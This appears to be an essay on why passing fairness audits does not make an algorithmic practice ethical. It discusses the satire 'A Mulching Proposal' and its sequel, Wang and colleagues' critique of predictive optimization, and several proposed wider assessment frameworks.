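Ten planted faults would be too few to tell good reviewers from mediocre ones, because people who miss a quarter of all faults would still find all ten about 6% of the time. The faults should also vary in kind, since someone who spots a crude rule about race may overlook a badly chosen target or an error like the one about asthma. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than usual, so the organisation should mix the planted models into their ordinary work.

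## A satirical proposal that satisfies every fairness test

Reviewers who caught every discriminatory model could still approve one that harmed all groups equally. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) satirizes this possibility. It is written like an ordinary case study of a fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that grinds elderly people into food. Researchers help the company make its algorithm fair, accountable and transparent, three qualities called for in many codes of AI ethics.

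At first it used volunteers and paid their families, but it ran short of volunteers. Its algorithm now searches social media and phone records for people with few social ties, and a second program checks their photographs for anyone who looks over 60. Drones then collect the people who are "both old and unloved".

### How the company passes

The researchers in the story test the algorithm on 900 photographs and find that it selects white cisgender men at a higher rate than any other group. The engineers add data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, trans people and people of colour, and the gaps nearly close. The table shows the share selected in three of the five gender categories.

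| | Cisgender men, before | After | Cisgender women, before | After | Trans women, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 44.6% | 44.6% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 3.2% | 46.3% |
| Asian-American | 22.2% | 52.2% | 16.3% | 51.3% | 1.2% | 49.6% |
| African-American | 26.9% | 46.9% | 11.2% | 51.1% | 1.9% | 49.1% |
| Latino | 16.9% | 56.9% | 18.7% | 48.2% | 1.2% | 51.1% |
| Native American | 14.4% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 54.2% | 0.8% | 48.8% |
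| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 11.6% | 51.6% | 7.8% | 48.6% | 1.1% | 51.1% |

Across all 30 combinations of race and gender, the rates ran from 0.7% to 44.6% before the fix and from 41.2% to 56.9% after it. The fix levelled down, leaving white cisgender men's risk at 44.6% and raising everyone else's towards or above that figure. If each combination contained 1,000 people, the company would now kill about 14,900 of the 30,000 instead of 2,700.

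If the categories are equal in size, the results pass the four-fifths rule for race and for gender separately, but a strict auditor could still object that some combinations of the two fail it. Only 43.1% of Latino cisgender men escape selection, compared with 58.8% of white non-binary people, a ratio of 0.73. More data collection might fix that, but it wouldn't improve anyone's opinion of the company.

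Keyes and colleagues write that they looked for an even spread of false positives and false negatives, but their tables give only selection rates. A false positive rate is also hard to define here. The company would count only the people who were younger or better loved than its software estimated, whereas anyone else would count everyone it selected, because killing any of them was wrong.

The company also offers appeals and explanations. Each drone gives its target ten seconds to object, and a human operator can reverse the decision. The drone lists every variable the algorithm used, such as how many birthday cards the person received, and the person's score on each. Relatives get the serial numbers of the resulting food products and 30 days to appeal. If they win, the company supplies a replacement elderly person at a discount. The company also promises not to sue outside researchers who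 examine its software.

### The argument without the joke

Written as premises and a conclusion, the argument is short:

1. A fairness audit compares how a practice treats the different groups subject to it.
2. A practice can treat all those groups equally and still be impermissible.
3. Therefore, passing a fairness audit does not show that a practice is permissible.

The satire provides the one example that the second premise needs. The company passed an audit that left out age, as New York's hiring audits do. An audit that included age would expose it, but the company could pass again by collecting lonely people of all ages at the same rate. Ten seconds is no real chance to appeal, but a month and a free lawyer would not make the practice acceptable, because killing people the rules correctly selected would be as wrong as killing people selected by mistake.

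The conclusion doesn't imply that gaps between groups are unimportant, or that a practice which fails an audit should stop. A vaccination programme that misses one group should usually try to reach that group rather than close. The argument also doesn't help people decide which practices are permissible. Readers of the satire don't need help to reject its proposal, but people disagree about whether jailing defendants before trial is permissible.

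### Whether organisations use metrics to judge purpose

Defenders of fairness metrics can reply that nobody designed the metrics to judge a system's purpose. This seems to be a good defence of the researchers. Equalized odds is a condition on errors, and it would be odd to blame Hardt and colleagues because it doesn't show whether the decision should be made at all. The reply is a weaker defence of an organisation that presents a good score on a fairness metric as evidence that its product is ethical.

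Some companies come close to doing this. Narayanan observes that vendors of hiring software use bias audits as a selling point, but as far as he knows, none has let independent researchers test whether its tools predict job performance. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) quotes HireVue's slogan, "Fast. Fair. Flexible.", and the lender Upstart's promise that future versions of its model "will continue to be fair".

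*Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of 58 critical works, retells the scholar Rodrigo Ochigame's account of an older example from insurance. When civil rights and feminist activists objected to American insurers pricing by risk group, the industry presented fairness as a complex technical matter. The debate then moved from whether insurers should sort people this way at all to whether their predictions were accurate.

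None of these companies explicitly argued that passing a test made its purpose acceptable. They hardly needed to, since few customers will take the word "fair" to mean a false positive rate. The examples come from critics and don't show how common the practice is, but they do show that the practice the satire criticizes exists.

### Killing according to local preference

*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by two of the original satirists and new colleagues, satirizes pluralistic alignment. This is the effort to make language models reflect the differing values of many communities instead of a single set. In the sequel, the company, now called ValueMulch, surveys 32 communities about whom they would like to kill and trains its models to comply.

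The company now measures error as the difference between the share of each group that the model selects and the share that the community prefers, and no longer aims for equal rates. In the three communities for which the paper gives figures, the error is at most 0.04 for every group, including immigrants, disabled people and dissidents.

Suppose a community wants to kill 30% of its immigrants and 2% of everyone else. A model that selects 31% and 2% has errors of 0.01 and 0. A model that selects no one has errors of 0.30 and 0.02, so it counts as much worse aligned. The test no longer requires equal treatment, so a model can pass by discriminating exactly as much as the community wants.

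The company lets communities choose whom to kill but not whether to kill. It throws away complaints and replaces them with computer-generated survey answers. It admits that aligning a model with a community opposed to mulching would produce results it never wants. Its safety benchmark "does not measure moral correctness; however, it is widely used".

Developers of real systems could reply that they would set limits no community may override, such as a ban on killing. This is sensible, but whether the system is ethical would then depend on those limits, and a survey of preferences cannot supply them because they are meant to overrule some of its results. In a non-satirical note, Hong and colleagues explain that they object to treating the choice of values as a technical problem, but do not think all alignment work is evil.

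### Objections to predicting what individuals will do

Real decisions rarely have such an obviously evil purpose, so Wang and colleagues ask whether an institution's tools deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise, and set aside whether the institution itself is just. They study what they call predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. A college that admits applicants according to their predicted first-year grades is doing this, but one that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers is not.

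Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight with serious consequences. The eight include COMPAS, the health-care cost score, and tools that predict child maltreatment, job performance and suicide. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. If one student is likely to drop out because she is failing and another because he is moving to a different city, extra tuition will help only her.
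- The model may predict the wrong thing, such as cost instead of illness.
- The training data may not match the people the tool assesses. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts detain too many people.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict. A simple formula with two features did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
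- Adjusting an algorithm does not remove the causes of gaps between groups. A court might do more good by helping defendants turn up for trial than by predicting who won't.
- Proper appeals require staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. None of the eight systems appeared to offer satisfactory ones.
- People respond to being scored. One proposal would have given kidneys to the patients whom a model expected to live longest after a transplant. Patients would then have had less reason to protect their kidneys, because people whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant.

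Wang and colleagues report some evidence for every one of the 56 combinations of system and objection, but much of it is partial, meaning it comes from a similar system or from their own analysis. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, all seven ratings are partial. The researchers blame developers' secrecy, which is plausible, but that doesn't make the evidence stronger.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to answer these objections before using such a tool, and they provide 27 questions to guide the answers. In their February 2023 draft, they called the whole category "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 published version, they say instead that its problems cause it to "fail on its own terms". The evidence supports this milder claim better, because a tool can break its developer's promises and still improve on what it replaces.

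### What the alternatives would be

That comparison is the best reply to Wang and colleagues. Human judges are inconsistent, and fixed rules can be crude or shaped by lobbying. Narayanan cites a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and others in which a risk model let courts jail up to 41.9% fewer defendants without increasing crime. If that is right, a court that rejects an imperfect model may keep many people in jail for no benefit.

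Wang and colleagues answer, much as Rudin does, that formulas simple enough to work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. Such formulas make decisions easier to explain and appeal. But a risk score worked out by hand is still a prediction about an individual, so it can have the wrong target or lead to the wrong intervention.

The simulation also leaves open whether courts should jail the remaining defendants. Narayanan describes a survey on this question, in which the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Respondents considered even short stays so harmful that detention could be justified only for someone extremely likely to commit a serious crime, and no existing risk tool can identify such people. The result depends on hypothetical choices and on weighing a defendant's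 suffering equally with a victim's, but it directly addresses the purpose of pretrial detention.

Kleinberg and others also defend prediction with the example of an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't change the weather, so you only need a forecast to decide whether to take one. Wang and colleagues found no comparable case among the decisions they studied. A high bail payment, for example, can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, so a court needs to know the effect of bail as well as the defendant's risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) is an overview of methods for estimating such effects.

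Predictions used to help people seem easier to defend than predictions used to jail them. Wang and colleagues accept that a tool needs less justification when it offers an opportunity, when little is at stake, or when people can go elsewhere. But a model uses money that could have paid for help. Suppose a city has €100,000 for grants of €1,000, and a simple income rule would send 40 of the 100 grants to families in serious need. If a model costs €30,000, the city can afford only 70 grants. To do as well as the rule, the model must send at least 40 of those 70, or about 57%, to families in serious need.

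*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) examines this choice between better prediction and wider access, and Narayanan reports that wider access is the better choice under some conditions. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a related model of aid, in which choosing individuals works better than choosing whole units, such as neighbourhoods, only if the units are fairly equal and the budget is large.

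Where nobody can predict success well, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. This could suit research grants or college places. They doubt it would suit bail, where drawing lots would treat similar defendants differently.

### Wider forms of assessment

Other researchers have proposed assessments that cover more than errors and group outcomes. Asking whether each one would stop Logan-Nolan Industries is a useful check.

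Lee, Floridi and Singh (2021), in *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness*, recommend using "key ethics indicators". A team first defines success in ethical terms, including possible harms and any fundamental rights at stake. Next, it identifies which inequalities and biases affect the outcome and decides how to address them, perhaps by changing something other than the model. Finally, it turns its aims into numbers, compares several models on all of them, and chooses the one that best fits the decision-maker's values.

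Their main example compares five models for mortgage lending. A random forest did better than naive Bayes on both total lending and loans to Black applicants, so choosing between those two was easy. A decision tree allowed $15.6 million more lending than logistic regression, or about 103 typical loans, but raised the refusal rate for Black applicants by 3.8 percentage points. The indicators show the trade-offs between models, but not how many loans would justify 38 more refusals per 1,000 Black applicants.

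The approach also allows for values that fairness metrics leave out. For instance, many missed payments disappear from American credit reports after seven years. Deleting them can make predictions less accurate and treats careful and careless borrowers alike, but it gives people a fresh start.

An honest answer to the question about fundamental rights would stop Logan-Nolan immediately. But the procedure doesn't specify what must happen when a right is at stake, and its last step depends on the decision-maker's values. The company's executives could choose nutrition, payments to families and racial balance as their indicators and pick the model that scored best.

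*What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) gives critics a larger role. It requires advisers to convince the people they advise and to seek out as many varied counterarguments as possible. Logan-Nolan's executives are easily convinced, but the company would also have to seek out arguments from the people it planned to kill. Amsterdam might also have fallen short, because it consulted its Participation Council but treated the council's advice to abandon the model as feedback on the design. The theory doesn't specify how long the search must continue or who decides whether an objection has been answered.

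A team that has already built a model has a reason to find it acceptable, so timing matters as well. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) offers questions for teams to discuss while they are still deciding whether to build one. The questions cover whether the predictive task is legitimate and whether the data suit it, and the team records its reasoning. Outsiders can then challenge that reasoning, but the team could still write down a bad reason and build the model.

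All these proposals assume that someone in the organisation can act on a bad answer. *Beyond Fairness Metrics* (Chen, Storchan and Kurshan, 2021) explains why that assumption may be wrong. Two of the three authors worked at the bank J.P. Morgan, and their list of ten practical obstacles contains little about statistics. Companies protect their models as trade secrets and buy data from brokers without knowing how good it is. A small group, mostly business executives, makes the main design decisions, while many of the engineers see only part of the system. Companies have overruled or dismantled ethics committees that got in the way.

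Chen and colleagues give a reason to ask who can delay or cancel a project, and whether that person's pay depends on its launch, but they don't provide a method for deciding whether a system is acceptable. They favour regulation, partly because a company has little incentive to block its own profitable product. But regulators often lack evidence until the harm is widespread, and the employees best placed to notice it early are legally protected as whistleblowers only in a few industries, such as finance.
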